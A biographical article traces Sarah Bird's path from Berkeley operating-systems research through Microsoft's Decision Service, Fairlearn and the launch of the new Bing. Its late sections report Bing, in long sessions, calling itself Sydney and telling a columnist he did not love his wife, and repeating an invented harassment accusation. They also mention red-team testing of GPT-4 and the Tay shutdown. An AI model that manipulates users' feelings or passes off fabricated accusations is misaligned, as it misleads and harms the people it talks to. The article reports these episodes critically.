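# Sarah Bird: from operating-systems research at Berkeley to Chief Product Officer of Responsible AI at Microsoft

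## Who Sarah Bird is, and her training in computer systems

Sarah Bird is a computer scientist and the Chief Product Officer of Responsible AI at Microsoft. According to Microsoft's profile of her, *Sarah Bird*, she leads a team that looks for new risks in AI systems, develops tests for them and builds controls to reduce them, for Microsoft's products and for customers who build with AI. She is also site lead for the company's engineering and research division in New York.

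"Responsible AI" is Microsoft's name for the work of making AI products fair, safe, secure and accountable. It takes research, policy and engineering, and Bird works mainly on the engineering. Suppose a hospital wants an assistant that summarises medical letters. A researcher might discover that the assistant sometimes invents a dose, and find a way to measure how often. Policy staff might then forbid release until invented doses fall below a fixed rate. An engineer has to build the test that counts them and the filter that catches the ones that remain. The assistant would run on a large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on text that answers in text, such as the models behind Microsoft's Copilot. If it could also take actions with tools, such as sending an email, it would be an agent.

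Bird studied processors and operating systems, not responsible AI. Her doctoral research was about how to share one computer among programs that compete for it.

### Texas and Berkeley

Bird earned a bachelor's degree in computer engineering from the University of Texas at Austin in 2007. Kertscher (2024), in *Meet the Woman in Charge of Responsible AI at Microsoft*, a profile for the university's alumni magazine, reports that she did research there with Lizy John, a professor of computer engineering, and worked at IBM through the engineering school's co-op programme, which places students in industry. By the age of 19 she was helping to design the processor of the Xbox 360, though Kertscher does not describe her share of that work. Bird recalls the excitement of developing technology "that then everyone used and I could have in my home", and thinks she might have taken another path without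 John's guidance. She also credits her later interest in responsible AI to the breadth of the university, where she took courses in Spanish and art history. She may be right, but she said this seventeen years after graduating, and her papers from the years following her degree are about hardware and operating systems.

She wrote those papers at the University of California, Berkeley, where she had three doctoral advisers: David Patterson, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's best-known prize; Krste Asanović, a computer architect; and Burton Smith, who was a Technical Fellow at Microsoft. Microsoft also helped fund her research well before it employed her, along with Intel, the university's matching fund and the US Department of Energy.

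Bird's group belonged to Berkeley's Parallel Computing Laboratory, or Par Lab. Patterson (2009) explained why the lab was needed in *Overview of the UC Berkeley Par Lab*. For forty years manufacturers had made processors faster by much the same means, until they reached a limit on power. After that, each new generation of chips had twice as many cores (separate processors on one chip) at about the same clock speed. Patterson quoted an earlier Berkeley report that called the change "actually a retreat from even greater challenges". It created a problem for software, because a program written as a single sequence of steps gains nothing from extra cores.

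### Many programs on one machine

The difficulty grows when several programs run at once. *Tessellation* (Liu, Klues and colleagues, 2009), on which Bird was the third of six authors, describes an ordinary case in which a user has several web applications open, listens to music and video chats with friends, all on a battery-powered device. The programs compete for cores, for cache (the small, fast memory on the chip) and for memory bandwidth, the rate at which data can move between the chip and main memory. They also have different requirements, since the video call must deliver each frame on time while a background job only has to finish reasonably soon.

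Operating systems of the period handled this with queues. In a 2010 keynote, *Operating System Resource Management*, Smith explained that the kernel (the central part of the operating system) keeps lists of threads that are ready to run, for example one per priority on each core. The core takes the first thread from its highest-priority non-empty list and runs it for a short time. Smith concluded that "tweaking current practice is clearly not enough".

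Scheduling priorities determine which thread runs first, but they don't guarantee a video call the memory bandwidth it needs to keep up its frame rate. Interruptions also hurt parallel programs more than others. If a program has divided its work evenly among eight cores and the operating system uses one of them for something else, the other seven finish early and wait for it. Liu and colleagues concluded that a single scheduler was unlikely to serve such a mixture of programs.

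### Tessellation

Their answer was a new operating system, Tessellation, which the Par Lab developed with Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. The name refers to a tiling or mosaic, as Berkeley Lab explains in *The FastOS and Tessellation Projects*. The tiles are containers called cells, and each holds all or part of a program, along with a guaranteed amount of the machine's resources. Colmenares, Bird and colleagues gave two examples of such guarantees in *Resource Management in the Tessellation Manycore OS* (2010): four processors for 10% of the time, or 2 gigabytes per second of bandwidth.

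Cells may take turns on the hardware, but all the cores of a cell start and stop together, so a program never runs with only some of its cores. A cell keeps its resources until the operating system explicitly revokes them, and the system then notifies the program so that it can adjust. Cells exchange messages only through channels that the kernel has authorised, which gives some security as well as speed. For example, a web browser could run an untrusted plug-in in a separate cell. Device drivers, the network and the file system also run in cells.

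Tessellation schedules work at two levels. At the upper level, the operating system distributes resources among cells, but infrequently, because every change takes time and disrupts the programs. At the lower level, each program assigns its own tasks to the cores in its cell, using whatever method suits it. A video decoder, for example, can divide up a frame without giving the operating system the details or accounting for other running programs.

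Tessellation can keep these guarantees only by turning away any new program that needs resources already promised to others. The user may then have to decide which programs to close.

Colmenares and colleagues tested an early prototype of about 22,000 lines of code on an Intel machine with two four-core processors and on RAMP Gold, a simulator built from reprogrammable chips that can model a 64-core processor. The simulator mattered because it could model hardware that reserves a fraction of memory bandwidth for each cell. Bird also made the case for such simulators in another 2010 paper, written with Patterson, Asanović and three others.

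To test isolation, the researchers gave one cell 32 cores and half of the bandwidth, and ran a memory-intensive benchmark in it. Two other cells, with 16 and 15 cores and a quarter of the bandwidth each, ran other benchmarks. The first benchmark took 5.70 million core-cycles on average when it ran alone. With the other cells active, it took 6.12 million with bandwidth reserved and 11.59 million without. Reserving bandwidth cut the slowdown from about 103% to about 7%, and the remaining 7% is smaller than the variation between runs. This is a strong result for isolation, but it comes from a simulator and depends on a hardware feature that the group was proposing manufacturers add.

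The researchers also tested whether dividing the machine was a good idea at all. They ran pairs of programs side by side in two cells and tried all 54 permitted ways to split the cores, cache and bandwidth. For comparison, they ran the two programs one after the other, each with the whole machine. This favored taking turns because it left out the cost of repeated switching. For some pairs, taking turns beat every possible split. For many others, the best split was substantially faster, but a poorly chosen one could be much worse. A simple linear model, derived from only ten sample points, led to a choice within 10% of the best one every time.

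By the time Colmenares, Bird and colleagues presented *Tessellation Operating System*, a conference poster, the kernel, the supporting software for programs and the network service had grown to roughly 85,000 lines. The Policy Service, which was to choose each cell's share, was still under development. In May 2013 Colmenares, Eads and ten colleagues, including Bird as fourth author, published a fuller account, also titled *Tessellation*, at the Design Automation Conference. They now emphasized adaptation, meaning that the system was to discover the mix of resources each program needed and keep adjusting it. They also examined how predictably programs performed and how well the operating system's own services ran inside cells. John Kubiatowicz, the Berkeley professor who presented the work, envisioned uses larger than laptops, such as rooms where people call up applications by touching a wall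 or table, as coondoggie reported on the news site Slashdot in *Futuristic UC Berkeley OS Tessellation Controls Discrete 'Manycore' Resources*. Later researchers who cite *Tessellation* (2013) include the designers of Shenango, a 2019 system.

### PACORA

A large group worked on Tessellation, but the method for choosing the shares is easier to connect with Bird personally. Her master's thesis of May 2010, *Software Knows Best*, had shown that fairly simple models can capture how a program's performance varies with its resources. In the keynote of the previous month, Smith had proposed treating the division of a machine as a problem in convex optimization, a branch of mathematics that finds the lowest point of bowl-shaped functions. Bird and Smith combined the two ideas in PACORA (Performance-Aware Convex Optimization for Resource Allocation), which they presented at a workshop in 2011. Microsoft's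 project page, *PACORA* (2016), lists only the two of them.

The method has four steps:

1. Measure how long each program takes to complete a unit of work, such as one frame of video, with different amounts of each resource.
2. Fit a convex curve to the measurements. This gives a function τ(r), the predicted run time of the program when it has resources r.
3. Give each program a penalty function π, which states how bad a given run time is. For a video call it might be zero up to the deadline for a frame and rise steeply after that.
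4. Choose the resources for all the programs together so as to make the total penalty as small as possible.

In symbols, if program *i* receives resources rᵢ and the machine has R in all, the last step is to

minimize Σ πᵢ(τᵢ(rᵢ)), subject to Σ rᵢ ≤ R and every rᵢ ≥ 0.

In an invented example with a single resource, a machine with 10 cores runs a video program and a batch job. Measurements show that the video program takes 30 milliseconds per frame on 4 cores and 20 on 8. Fitting a curve of the form "constant plus something divided by the number of cores" gives 10 + 80/c, where c is the number of cores a program gets. More cores cannot speed up the first 10 milliseconds of work, but they can share the other 80. Frames are due every 30 milliseconds, and each millisecond beyond that adds a penalty of 2 points. The batch job has no deadline, but it has a penalty of 48/c, which shrinks as it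 gets more cores.

| Cores for video | Cores for batch job | Frame time (ms) | Video penalty | Batch penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 36.7 | 13.3 | 6.9 | 20.2 |
| 4 | 6 | 30.0 | 0 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| 5 | 5 | 26.0 | 0 | 9.6 | 9.6 |
| 6 | 4 | 23.3 | 0 | 12.0 | 12.0 |

The best split gives 4 cores to the video program and 6 to the batch job. A fifth core would make the video program faster, but nobody would benefit because the frames already arrive on time. In the batch job, that core lowers the penalty from 9.6 to 8. Taking a core away from the video program would add a large penalty. If the user closes the video, the operating system recalculates the split and gives the batch job all 10 cores.

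Trying every split is easy with two programs and one resource, but not with dozens of programs and several resources. The larger problem is easier to solve if the functions involved are convex. A function is convex if a straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. Run time often has roughly this shape, because each extra core helps less than the one before. If the penalty is also convex and never falls as run time increases, then π(τ(r)) is convex in the resources, and so is the sum over all programs. A procedure that keeps lowering the total penalty will then reach the best allocation, without getting stuck at one that is only better than similar allocations. Such procedures are also fast, which matters because the operating system has to redo the calculation whenever the user opens or closes a program.

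Using convex curves makes the model somewhat less realistic. A program may speed up abruptly once all its data fit in the cache, and a convex curve will smooth over the jump. Cores also come in whole numbers, so a solution of 4.3 cores needs rounding. Less obviously, a program's run time must depend on its own resources and not on what other programs are doing. In the isolation test of 2010, the same program on the same 32 cores took either 6.12 or 11.59 million core-cycles, depending on whether other programs could take some of its bandwidth. No curve fitted to its cores alone could predict both. PACORA therefore needs isolation like that provided by Tessellation's cells, and Colmenares and colleagues had expected such isolation to make accurate models possible.

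PACORA usefully separates two questions that priorities combine. The machine can measure how a program responds to resources, and people decide how much a late frame matters, which they can state in milliseconds. Programmers do not have to work out how many gigabytes per second their frame rate requires, which few of them know.

Bird completed her dissertation, *Optimizing Resource Allocations for Dynamic Interactive Applications*, in the spring of 2014. *Scalable System Scheduling for HPC and Big Data* (2017), a comparison of the software that assigns work to large groups of computers, cites both the dissertation and the 2011 PACORA paper. Microsoft describes PACORA as a framework for both cloud systems and ordinary operating systems. Researchers still pursue the general approach at that scale. In *CvxCluster*, Nnorom, Boyd and Levis (2026) use convex optimization to assign tasks to the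 servers of a cluster, where the number of possible assignments grows exponentially, and report solving such problems 100 to 1,000 times faster.

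## Microsoft Research and Facebook, 2013 to 2019: from systems to AI ethics

Bird joined Microsoft Research in New York in 2013. Published accounts of the next six years conflict. According to a profile on Ayesha Khanna's website, she started at Microsoft as a technical adviser. But Bird said in *Responsible AI in Practice with Sarah Bird*, a December 2019 episode of the TWIML AI Podcast, that she first did research in the group of John Langford, a machine-learning specialist, then spent a year as technical adviser, then went to Facebook. A copy of her CV on Stackforce, a recruitment site, gives the same order, with the months.

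| Dates | Post |
|---|---|
| September 2013 to June 2016 | Postdoctoral researcher, Microsoft (until May 2014 jointly with New York University) |
| July 2016 to May 2017 | Technical adviser, Microsoft |
| May 2017 to January 2019 | Technical program manager, Facebook |
| From February 2019 | Microsoft again |

The copy has at least one mistake. It gives February 2019 as the start of her present title, but the podcast's host introduced her as a principal program manager that December. Its dates for her moves between companies do fit conference programmes. O'Reilly, a technology publisher, listed her under Facebook in July 2018 and under Microsoft in April 2019. She almost certainly joined Microsoft as a researcher in 2013, some months before finishing her dissertation, and became a technical adviser in 2016.

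Bird was a technical adviser to Microsoft's Data Group, according to her 2018 biography for the ISC conference. A technical adviser at Microsoft works for one executive and helps with special projects. Bird has said the post taught her about strategy and how to run an organisation. She did her main technical work of the period earlier, in Langford's group.

### The Decision Service

Suppose a news website tries to show each visitor the article they are most likely to click. It could learn from its records, but if it has shown teenagers only politics, it can't use those records to find out whether they prefer sport. More records of the same kind won't help, so the site has to try both.

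The usual way to do this is an A/B test, which gives some visitors version A and others version B and compares the results. Every new version needs its own share of the traffic. Agarwal, Bird and colleagues (2016), in *A Multiworld Testing Decision Service*, described a cheaper method and a cloud service that carries it out. They later revised the paper as *Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt*. ("Technical debt" is the future cost of shortcuts in software.)

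The method comes from research on contextual bandits, programs that repeatedly choose an action, such as an article, in a given context, such as the visitor's age and location. The program then observes a reward, such as a click, but only for the action it chose. A rule that assigns an action to every context is a policy. The service improves its policy in a loop:

1. **Explore.** Usually follow the current policy, but with a fixed probability choose at random.
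2. **Log.** Record the context, the action, the reward and the probability with which the service chose that action.
3. **Learn.** Use these records to find a policy with a higher expected reward.
4. **Deploy.** Put the new policy into use, and continue exploring.

The probability in step 2 makes it possible to value a policy that the site has never run. To do so, take the visits on which the service happened to choose what the new policy would have chosen. Divide each reward by the probability of that choice, add up the results and divide by the total number of visits. In symbols, the estimated value of a policy π over N visits is

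(1/N) Σ rₜ/pₜ, summed over the visits where π(xₜ) = aₜ,

where xₜ is the context of visit t, aₜ the action, rₜ the reward and pₜ the probability.

For example, suppose a site shows option B at random on a fifth of 500 visits and option A on the rest, and B gets 10 clicks. Each click on B counts as five, because the site showed B only one time in five. The estimated click rate if the site always showed B is therefore (10/0.2)/500, or 10%. Now suppose that 200 of the visits came from teenagers and 300 from adults.

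| Visitors | Clicks on A | Clicks on B |
|---|---|---|
| Teenagers | 8 from 160 visits | 8 from 40 visits |
| Adults | 24 from 240 visits | 2 from 60 visits |

Always showing A has a value of (32/0.8)/500, or 8%. Showing B to teenagers and A to adults has a value of (8/0.2 + 24/0.8)/500, or 14%, which can be calculated even if nobody ran that policy or thought of it before collecting the data.

The same records can be used to evaluate any number of policies. The data needed with this method grow only with the logarithm of the number of policies, whereas A/B testing needs data in proportion to that number. Agarwal and colleagues cite a realistic case in which evaluating a billion policies takes no more data than 21 A/B tests. The estimate becomes unreliable when probabilities are small. If the site had shown B on only 1% of visits, a single chance click would have added 20 percentage points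 to the estimate, and if it had never shown B, there would have been no data on B to estimate from.

The formula is simple, but software often corrupts the records it depends on. An editor may override the chosen article, and the software may then log the replacement with the probability of the original choice. When Agarwal and colleagues introduced this error into 10% of the training data from a real site, a policy's estimated performance differed by a factor of three between training and testing. When they gave the learning program access to the action the service had chosen, the factor was 8.7. With correct records, the two estimates stayed within 5% of each other. Bird recalled that the infrastructure "would get in the way" when people tried to use such algorithms, so the team designed a system that was "correct by construction". To avoid these errors, the service records everything at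 the moment of decision and waits a fixed time for every reward.

It also has to keep learning, because news goes stale. A policy trained on one day's data from MSN, Microsoft's news site, got only 73% of the click rate of a freshly trained policy on the second day and 46% on the third.

MSN was the largest deployment, with tens of millions of users. Editors had ranked the articles on its homepage, and earlier attempts to beat them with machine learning had failed. In a two-week A/B test, the Decision Service raised the click rate by more than 25% on one part of the page and by 5.3% on another part with ten times the traffic. Longer-term measures such as the length of visits held steady or improved, so the service was probably not just promoting clickbait. MSN made it the default for logged-in users in early 2016.

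At Complex, a much smaller publisher, clicks were more than 30% higher than with the editors' choices. TrackRevenue, which chooses landing pages for advertisements, gained 18% over a similar algorithm that ignored context, which isolates the effect of using context. Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, had to decide how long to wait for an unresponsive virtual machine before moving its work elsewhere. The researchers estimated that the system would cut wasted time by 19%, but they based this on past data, before the system went live.

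The twelve authors appear in alphabetical order, so Bird's position as second doesn't indicate how much she contributed, but she presented the system in 2015 at a workshop of NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Microsoft later turned the system into a commercial product, Personalizer.

### Experiments that nobody designs

On MSN, the service picked the top article at random a third of the time to learn from the reader's reaction. A dull article does the reader little harm. Bird traces her interest in ethics to customers who had a more serious use in mind. In *Is Responsible AI Possible?* (2025), an interview on the Syntax podcast, she recalled asking potential customers what they would do with the technology. Some wanted it to interview people automatically, and her reaction was "maybe you could, but should you?" To learn which applicants do well, such a system would have to vary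 its decisions on real applicants, and some of them would miss out on a job so that it could collect data.

She told this story about nine years later, but documents from the time support its outline. Microsoft's project page *The Rise of Autonomous Experimentation* (2016), dated 18 February, lists three people: Bird; Kate Crawford, a scholar of the social effects of data; and Hanna Wallach, a machine-learning researcher who later worked with Bird on measurement. They complained that there was very little debate, even among scientists, about how such systems experiment on people. Others were beginning to discuss the ethics of online tests too. Four days later, a *Workshop on the Ethics of Online Experimentation* (2016) met in San Francisco to consider trials that often had hundreds of thousands of subjects.

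The project led to a paper that autumn, *Exploring or Exploiting?* (Bird, Barocas and colleagues, 2016). Bird and colleagues note that computer scientists have long run large experiments on users, and that some, such as Facebook's, have caused controversy. They focus on systems that experiment autonomously. In an ordinary A/B test, a person chooses the versions and decides when to stop, so a colleague or an ethics board can examine the plan. An autonomous system continually chooses what to try next and on whom, so there is no finished plan to examine. Bird and colleagues considered this urgent because companies were already trying such techniques on a massive scale, and because transport and healthcare could come to depend on them. They asked how to design autonomous systems, how these systems affect users, and why some common safeguards fail.

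In a talk at New York University that November, they applied three principles from the ethics of research on human subjects:

- **Respect for persons** means protecting users' autonomy. Consent is difficult here, because nobody can tell users in advance what the system will try on them.
- **Beneficence** means keeping the risk to users low. Agarwal and colleagues had suggested that their service could set weekly activity targets on a health device, where a badly chosen experiment could do more harm than a dull article.
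- **Justice** means distributing the risk fairly. A system that explores most where it is least certain will experiment most on people unlike its earlier users.

A defender of the Decision Service could reply that site operators who run no experiments also impose an untested choice on everybody, and never find out whether it was a bad one. That is a fair point about news articles. The service also lets engineers compare a policy with a safe alternative in real time and withdraw it if its reward is low. But if the reward is clicks, the comparison will miss any harm that does not reduce clicks. The three principles concern consent and who bears the risk, and engineers cannot settle those questions by estimating average reward.

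*Exploring or Exploiting?* does not say how much exploration is acceptable or who should approve it, so it is more useful as a statement of the problem than as a set of rules. A later article in Issues in Science and Technology, *AI Lacks Ethic Checks for Human Experimentation*, makes the same complaint, that social media and generative AI constantly experiment on people without institutional checks.

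Bird's role in this paper is clearer than in the earlier one. The slides of the talk list Bird as the first author, followed by Solon Barocas, Crawford, Fernando Diaz and Wallach in alphabetical order, which normally means that the first author is the lead author. Microsoft's page for the paper leaves out Diaz, but the research institute Data & Society also names him as an author.

### Who founded FATE

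The same people started FATE, the Microsoft Research group on fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics in AI. The group combines computer science with fields such as sociology and law, according to Microsoft Research's *FATE*. Kertscher credits Bird with starting Microsoft's first research group on AI ethics in 2017, but this probably gets the year wrong and overstates her role.

Bird has said that she, Wallach and Crawford formed the group during her postdoctoral work, which ended in June 2016. The project page of February 2016 shows the three already working together, and by May 2017 Bird had left for Facebook. This evidence best fits a founding date of 2016 or slightly earlier, but none of it gives a formal date.

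Sources also differ on who founded FATE. When Diaz joined its Montreal laboratory, Microsoft Research wrote that he had founded FATE in New York with Crawford and Wallach, and did not mention Bird. The World Economic Forum's *Kate Crawford* calls Crawford a co-founder. Microsoft calls Bird "one of the founding researchers", which is the most defensible description. She was there at the beginning and led one of the first papers, but she was an engineer finishing a temporary research post, and others have at least as good a claim to have started the group.

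### ONNX and PyTorch 1.0

At Facebook, Bird worked between Facebook AI Research and Applied Machine Learning, the group that put AI into products. Her job was to get research into use faster, and two of her projects dealt with software problems that slowed this work.

Developers build neural networks in frameworks, software libraries that supply the standard parts. In 2017 each framework stored models in its own way, so a model trained in one could not easily run in another. ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange) is an open file format that describes a model as a series of standard operations, which any compatible program can read. Connecting five frameworks to six kinds of hardware would otherwise take up to thirty converters. A common format reduces that to eleven, because each framework needs only a way to write the format and each kind of hardware a way to read it.

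Facebook developed PyTorch, a framework that researchers liked because they could write and change a model as ordinary Python code. This reliance on Python was a drawback in products, which may have to run without it on phones or busy servers. Version 1.0, released in December 2018, let developers convert a model into a form that runs without Python.

Amazon, Facebook and Microsoft created ONNX together. Bird told the TWIML AI Podcast that she "started" the project, while her ISC biography calls her one of its co-creators and "a leader" in PyTorch 1.0. A technical program manager coordinates engineers across teams, and often across companies, so these descriptions are plausible, but they do not show that she designed the format or wrote the code.

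Microsoft now lists ONNX and PyTorch among the "responsible AI tools" whose product development she led. This is misleading, because both are general machine-learning software. The error may have come from editing, since a longer biography on the TWIML site lists Fairlearn, SmartNoise and InterpretML as the responsible AI tools and mentions ONNX and PyTorch in a separate sentence about open-source work.

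### Facebook's AI ethics group

Microsoft also calls Bird a founding member of Facebook's AI ethics group. The best evidence that she worked on AI ethics there is the ISC biography, which was written while she was at the company and lists the subject as her current focus. After she left, O'Reilly (2019) said only that she had "worked on AI fairness in Facebook". Microsoft's *Fireside chat with Jeana Jorgensen and Sarah Bird* describes her as "part of" the ethics team. None of these accounts names the other members or describes anything the group produced. She clearly worked on AI ethics at Facebook by 2018, but the only source for the claim that she helped found the group is Microsoft's later biography.

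### A conference for work that fell between two fields

Her part in founding MLSys, a research conference on machine learning and computer systems, is much better supported. She recalled "some dark days" when work combining the two fields was hard to publish, because machine-learning reviewers considered it systems research and systems reviewers did not. The Decision Service is a good example, since its mathematics came largely from earlier papers and much of what was new was in making the software record the right numbers.

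Bird had helped run workshops on the subject at NIPS. In 2018 she was one of eight people on the organising committee that established the conference, which was first called SysML. Ameet Talwalkar led the committee as programme chair, with Dimitris Papailiopoulos as co-chair. The organisers chose reviewers from both fields and had them judge all the papers together.

*MLSys* (Ratner, Alistarh et al., 2019), a white paper with nearly seventy authors including Bird, explains why the conference was necessary. Models were doing well on benchmarks, but companies struggled to use them, often because of the surrounding hardware and software. Cost was one obstacle. The original standard way to train an image classifier on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, took 13 days and $2,300 of computing. The paper also lists fairness, privacy and interpretability (how far people can understand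 a model's decisions), alongside power and speed, as requirements that engineers should design for.

The conference was also open to research that uses machine learning to run computer systems. Bird told the TWIML AI Podcast that this was "the flavor of my thesis". PACORA modeled programs as they ran and used the models to divide the machine's resources among them, although she added that the final step was not purely machine learning.

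## Return to Microsoft in 2019: fairness tools, GitHub Copilot and the new Bing

Bird returned to Microsoft in 2019 as a principal program manager in Azure AI, which sells AI tools to other companies through the cloud business. According to a biography O'Reilly published that September, she led Azure AI's strategy for research and emerging technology. She also led the development of responsible AI tools in Azure Machine Learning, a service where customers train and run their own models, and sat on Aether, Microsoft's internal committee on the ethics and effects of AI.

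By August 2023 she led 85 people, according to CTech's *Bird's eye view*, an interview on an Israeli technology news site. CTech placed them in a responsible AI department run by Natasha Crampton. But Wallach, who worked with both women, said in Microsoft Research's *AI Frontiers with Hanna Wallach*, a podcast from the same year, that Crampton's Office of Responsible AI supplied the policy and governance, while Bird's team, in the AI platform group, ran many of the engineering efforts. Wallach is the better source on this, and her account fits Bird's title of Responsible AI Lead, Azure AI, in QCon New York's *Speaker*, a conference biography from about June 2023.

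### The Responsible AI Standard

The Responsible AI Standard is Microsoft's set of rules for what its teams must do before and after they release an AI system. The company introduced a first version internally in autumn 2019. Bird told CTech that it "was not very actionable", because it required teams to make a system fair but gave little guidance on how.

The second version, which Microsoft (2022) published that June, sets goals for each of six principles and lists the steps required to meet each goal. The principles are fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, inclusiveness, transparency, and accountability. Under accountability, for example, every team must assess a system's impact on people and society early, typically while defining the product.

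Bird told CTech that fairness has three goals: a system should work equally well for different groups, it should not allocate things such as credit unfairly, and it should not stereotype or demean people. Microsoft had already fallen short of the first goal. In March 2020 an academic study found that speech recognition from across the industry made nearly twice as many errors for some Black speakers as for white ones, and Microsoft concluded that its own tests had not covered enough varieties of speech. To comply with the Standard, the company also began withdrawing features of its Azure Face service that inferred people's emotions, gender or age.

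Bird's exact role is unclear. Microsoft says she "contributed to the creation" of the Standard, while according to Khanna's website the company defined the requirements "under Bird's leadership". "Contributed" is the safer word, because more than 30 researchers, lawyers, designers and engineers wrote the second version, according to a Microsoft reference guide that does not name them.

### Fairlearn

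Two of the Standard's fairness goals require teams to compare how a system performs for different groups. Fairlearn is an open-source toolkit for making these comparisons and reducing the gaps they reveal. Bird, Miroslav Dudík, Wallach and Kathleen Walker described it in Microsoft's 2020 white paper *Fairlearn*.

The user picks a sensitive feature, such as sex or age, and a performance measure. Fairlearn then calculates that measure for each group. Suppose a bank uses a model to approve loans, and 200 people from each of two groups apply.

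| Group | Would repay | Of these, approved | Would not repay | Of these, approved | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 70 (70%) | 100 | 10 (10%) | 40% |
| B | 50 | 35 (70%) | 150 | 15 (10%) | 25% |

One criterion, demographic parity, requires equal approval rates, and the model misses it by 40 − 25 = 15 percentage points. Another, equalized odds, requires equal approval rates among those who would repay and, separately, among those who would not. The model has no gap by this criterion.

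The bank could therefore argue that it treats equally reliable applicants alike. A critic could answer that fewer people in group B can repay because of past discrimination, and that the model helps perpetuate that disparity. Bird similarly told CTech that a model can be accurate and still produce an unfair outcome by reinforcing an imbalance. Fairlearn cannot settle the argument, and Bird and her co-authors wrote that no single definition of fairness suits every system. Equalized odds is also difficult to apply in practice because a bank never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid, a gap in the data that the Decision Service filled by exploring.

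If the bank decides to reduce the gap, the 2020 toolkit offers two ways. The first leaves the trained model alone and changes the cut-off for approval. If the model scores each applicant's risk of default, Fairlearn looks for a separate cut-off for each group that makes approval rates match while keeping accuracy as high as possible. This is quick, but the bank must know each applicant's group when it makes the decision, and in some fields the law forbids using that information.

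The second way changes the model. In symbols, Fairlearn looks for a model h that will

minimize error(h), subject to |approval rate for A − approval rate for B| ≤ ε,

where ε is the largest gap the bank will accept. It does this by repeatedly changing how much each past record counts in training. If the current model approves too few people in group B, the next round gives more weight to records that push the model towards approving them. After 10 to 20 rounds the result meets the limit, and the bank doesn't need to know anyone's group when it uses the model. By trying several values of ε, it can also see how much accuracy each reduction in the gap costs.

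Equalizing approval rates usually makes some lending decisions worse. To approve 40% of group B, the bank must lend to 80 people. Only 50 people in the group would repay, so at least 30 of the borrowers would default. If the bank instead cuts group A's approval rate to 25%, it must turn away at least 50 people who would have repaid.

Bird helped to turn Fairlearn from research code into a toolkit, but she probably did not start the project, although the TWIML site calls her a co-founder. In *Fairlearn*, Weerts, Dudík and colleagues (2023) date the project's start to May 2018, when she was still at Facebook. It began as code to accompany a research paper by Dudík, Wallach, Langford and two others. When some of these researchers tried to bring it into industry, they found that few practitioners needed the algorithm. Most first needed to find out whether their system was unfair, so assessment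 became a central part of the toolkit. This was product work, and Bird's claim to have led it is credible. Weerts and colleagues thank her, among others, for "critical contributions to the initial Fairlearn project".

Microsoft has not controlled Fairlearn since 2021, though four of its six maintainers in 2023 had worked on it at the company. Bird was not one of the six. The maintainers had by then added more methods, including one that removes correlations with a sensitive feature from the data before training. *Human-AI Interaction Design Standards* (2025) still recommends the toolkit for checking hiring systems and predictions of students' performance.

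Her longer biography lists two more open-source tools. InterpretML helps developers understand how a model reaches its predictions. SmartNoise adds random noise to statistics so that they reveal very little about any one person.

### GitHub Copilot and the new Bing

The 2020 white paper listed harms that Fairlearn could not address directly, including stereotyping and abusive language. These became much more pressing when Microsoft began to sell products that generate text. GitHub Copilot, an assistant that suggests code to programmers, was an early example. According to QCon's biography, Bird led its responsible AI development, whereas Microsoft's current biography describes her as one of those who "helped teams develop and ship" it. Neither gives details of the work.

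There is better evidence for her part in the new Bing, a search engine with a chatbot that Microsoft launched on 7 February 2023. According to her biographies from the period, she led the cross-company team that worked to develop it responsibly. Wallach confirms that Bird's group ran much of the engineering needed to put OpenAI's models into Microsoft products safely. A photograph in Davalos (2024), *Microsoft knows you love tricking its AI chatbots into doing weird stuff*, shows Bird at the company's headquarters on launch day. But she was one of several people in charge of making Bing safe, since Wallach led the research on harmful content and Bing's own engineers were heavily involved.

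Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023) describes the protections. When a user asked a question, the system searched the web and sent the question, the recent conversation and the top search results to GPT-4, OpenAI's LLM, along with a "metaprompt" of standing instructions. The metaprompt instructed the model to base factual answers on the search results, and the answers carried links so users could check them. Classifiers, models that sort text into categories, checked both the user's message and the reply for material such as hate speech. If they found any, Bing could withhold the reply, change the subject or send the user to ordinary search. Users had to sign in, and Microsoft admitted them gradually from a waiting list.

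Microsoft warned that Bing's answers could still contain claims that were not in the sources, especially about calculations, company finances, dates and prices. CTech recounts a more serious failure, which began when ChatGPT invented an accusation of sexual harassment against an American law professor, who wrote a newspaper column about it. When a reporter later asked Bing, it repeated the accusation and cited the column as a source. A link lets users check an answer, but it does not guarantee that the page supports it. Asked about the case, Bird said that Bing was still making mistakes in places and that her colleagues were working to reduce them.

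### The long conversations of February 2023

In March 2016 Microsoft shut down its chatbot Tay within 16 hours of its launch, after it posted praise for Hitler on Twitter. Bird called Tay "a very important learning experience". For the new Bing, Microsoft and OpenAI began testing GPT-4 in late summer 2022, trying to make it produce harmful replies. Microsoft then ran many rounds of tests on Bing.

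In a long conversation with Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, Bing called itself Sydney, declared its love for him and told him that he did not really love his wife. WFAE (2023) reported that Roose found the conversation "extremely disturbing". In a post quoted by GeekWire, Microsoft said that such problems tended to arise in sessions of 15 or more questions, when Bing could become repetitive or users could provoke it into an unintended tone.

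On 17 February Microsoft limited users to five turns per session and 50 per day, a turn being one question and one reply. Microsoft explained in its notice of the change, *The new Bing & Edge*, that very long sessions could confuse the model and that the context had to be cleared after each session. The model received the recent conversation with every question, so one strange reply could probably encourage another until the context was cleared. Microsoft also reported that most people found their answer within five turns and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages.

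The limit addressed the symptom rather than its cause, and users complained. Four days after introducing it, Microsoft raised it to six turns per session and 60 per day, according to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft is Slowly Bringing Bing Chat Back*.

Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft vice president, told WFAE's reporter that "we didn't quite predict that people would use the technology in this way". Microsoft went further in *The new Bing and Edge increasing limits on chat sessions*, arguing that internal testing would not normally find such long chats and that the purpose of a limited preview was to find them. This is partly right, since the preview exposed the problem within about a week and before general release. But the preview was not small, with testers in more than 169 countries according to Microsoft's post on the first week, and 15 questions is not an unusual length for a conversation. A few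 testers could have found the problem in an afternoon if Microsoft had asked them to hold longer chats.

Six months later, Bird told CTech that Bing "was not fully tested until it reached the users", and that her colleagues had expected to adapt it quickly. Every day they looked for patterns in the examples people sent them and adjusted the system, for instance by rewriting its standing instructions. "Frankly we were very happy with the outcome", she said. She was less definite about Sydney, saying that researchers and linguists were still working out when it is acceptable for a chatbot to behave like a human.

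### Measuring harm automatically

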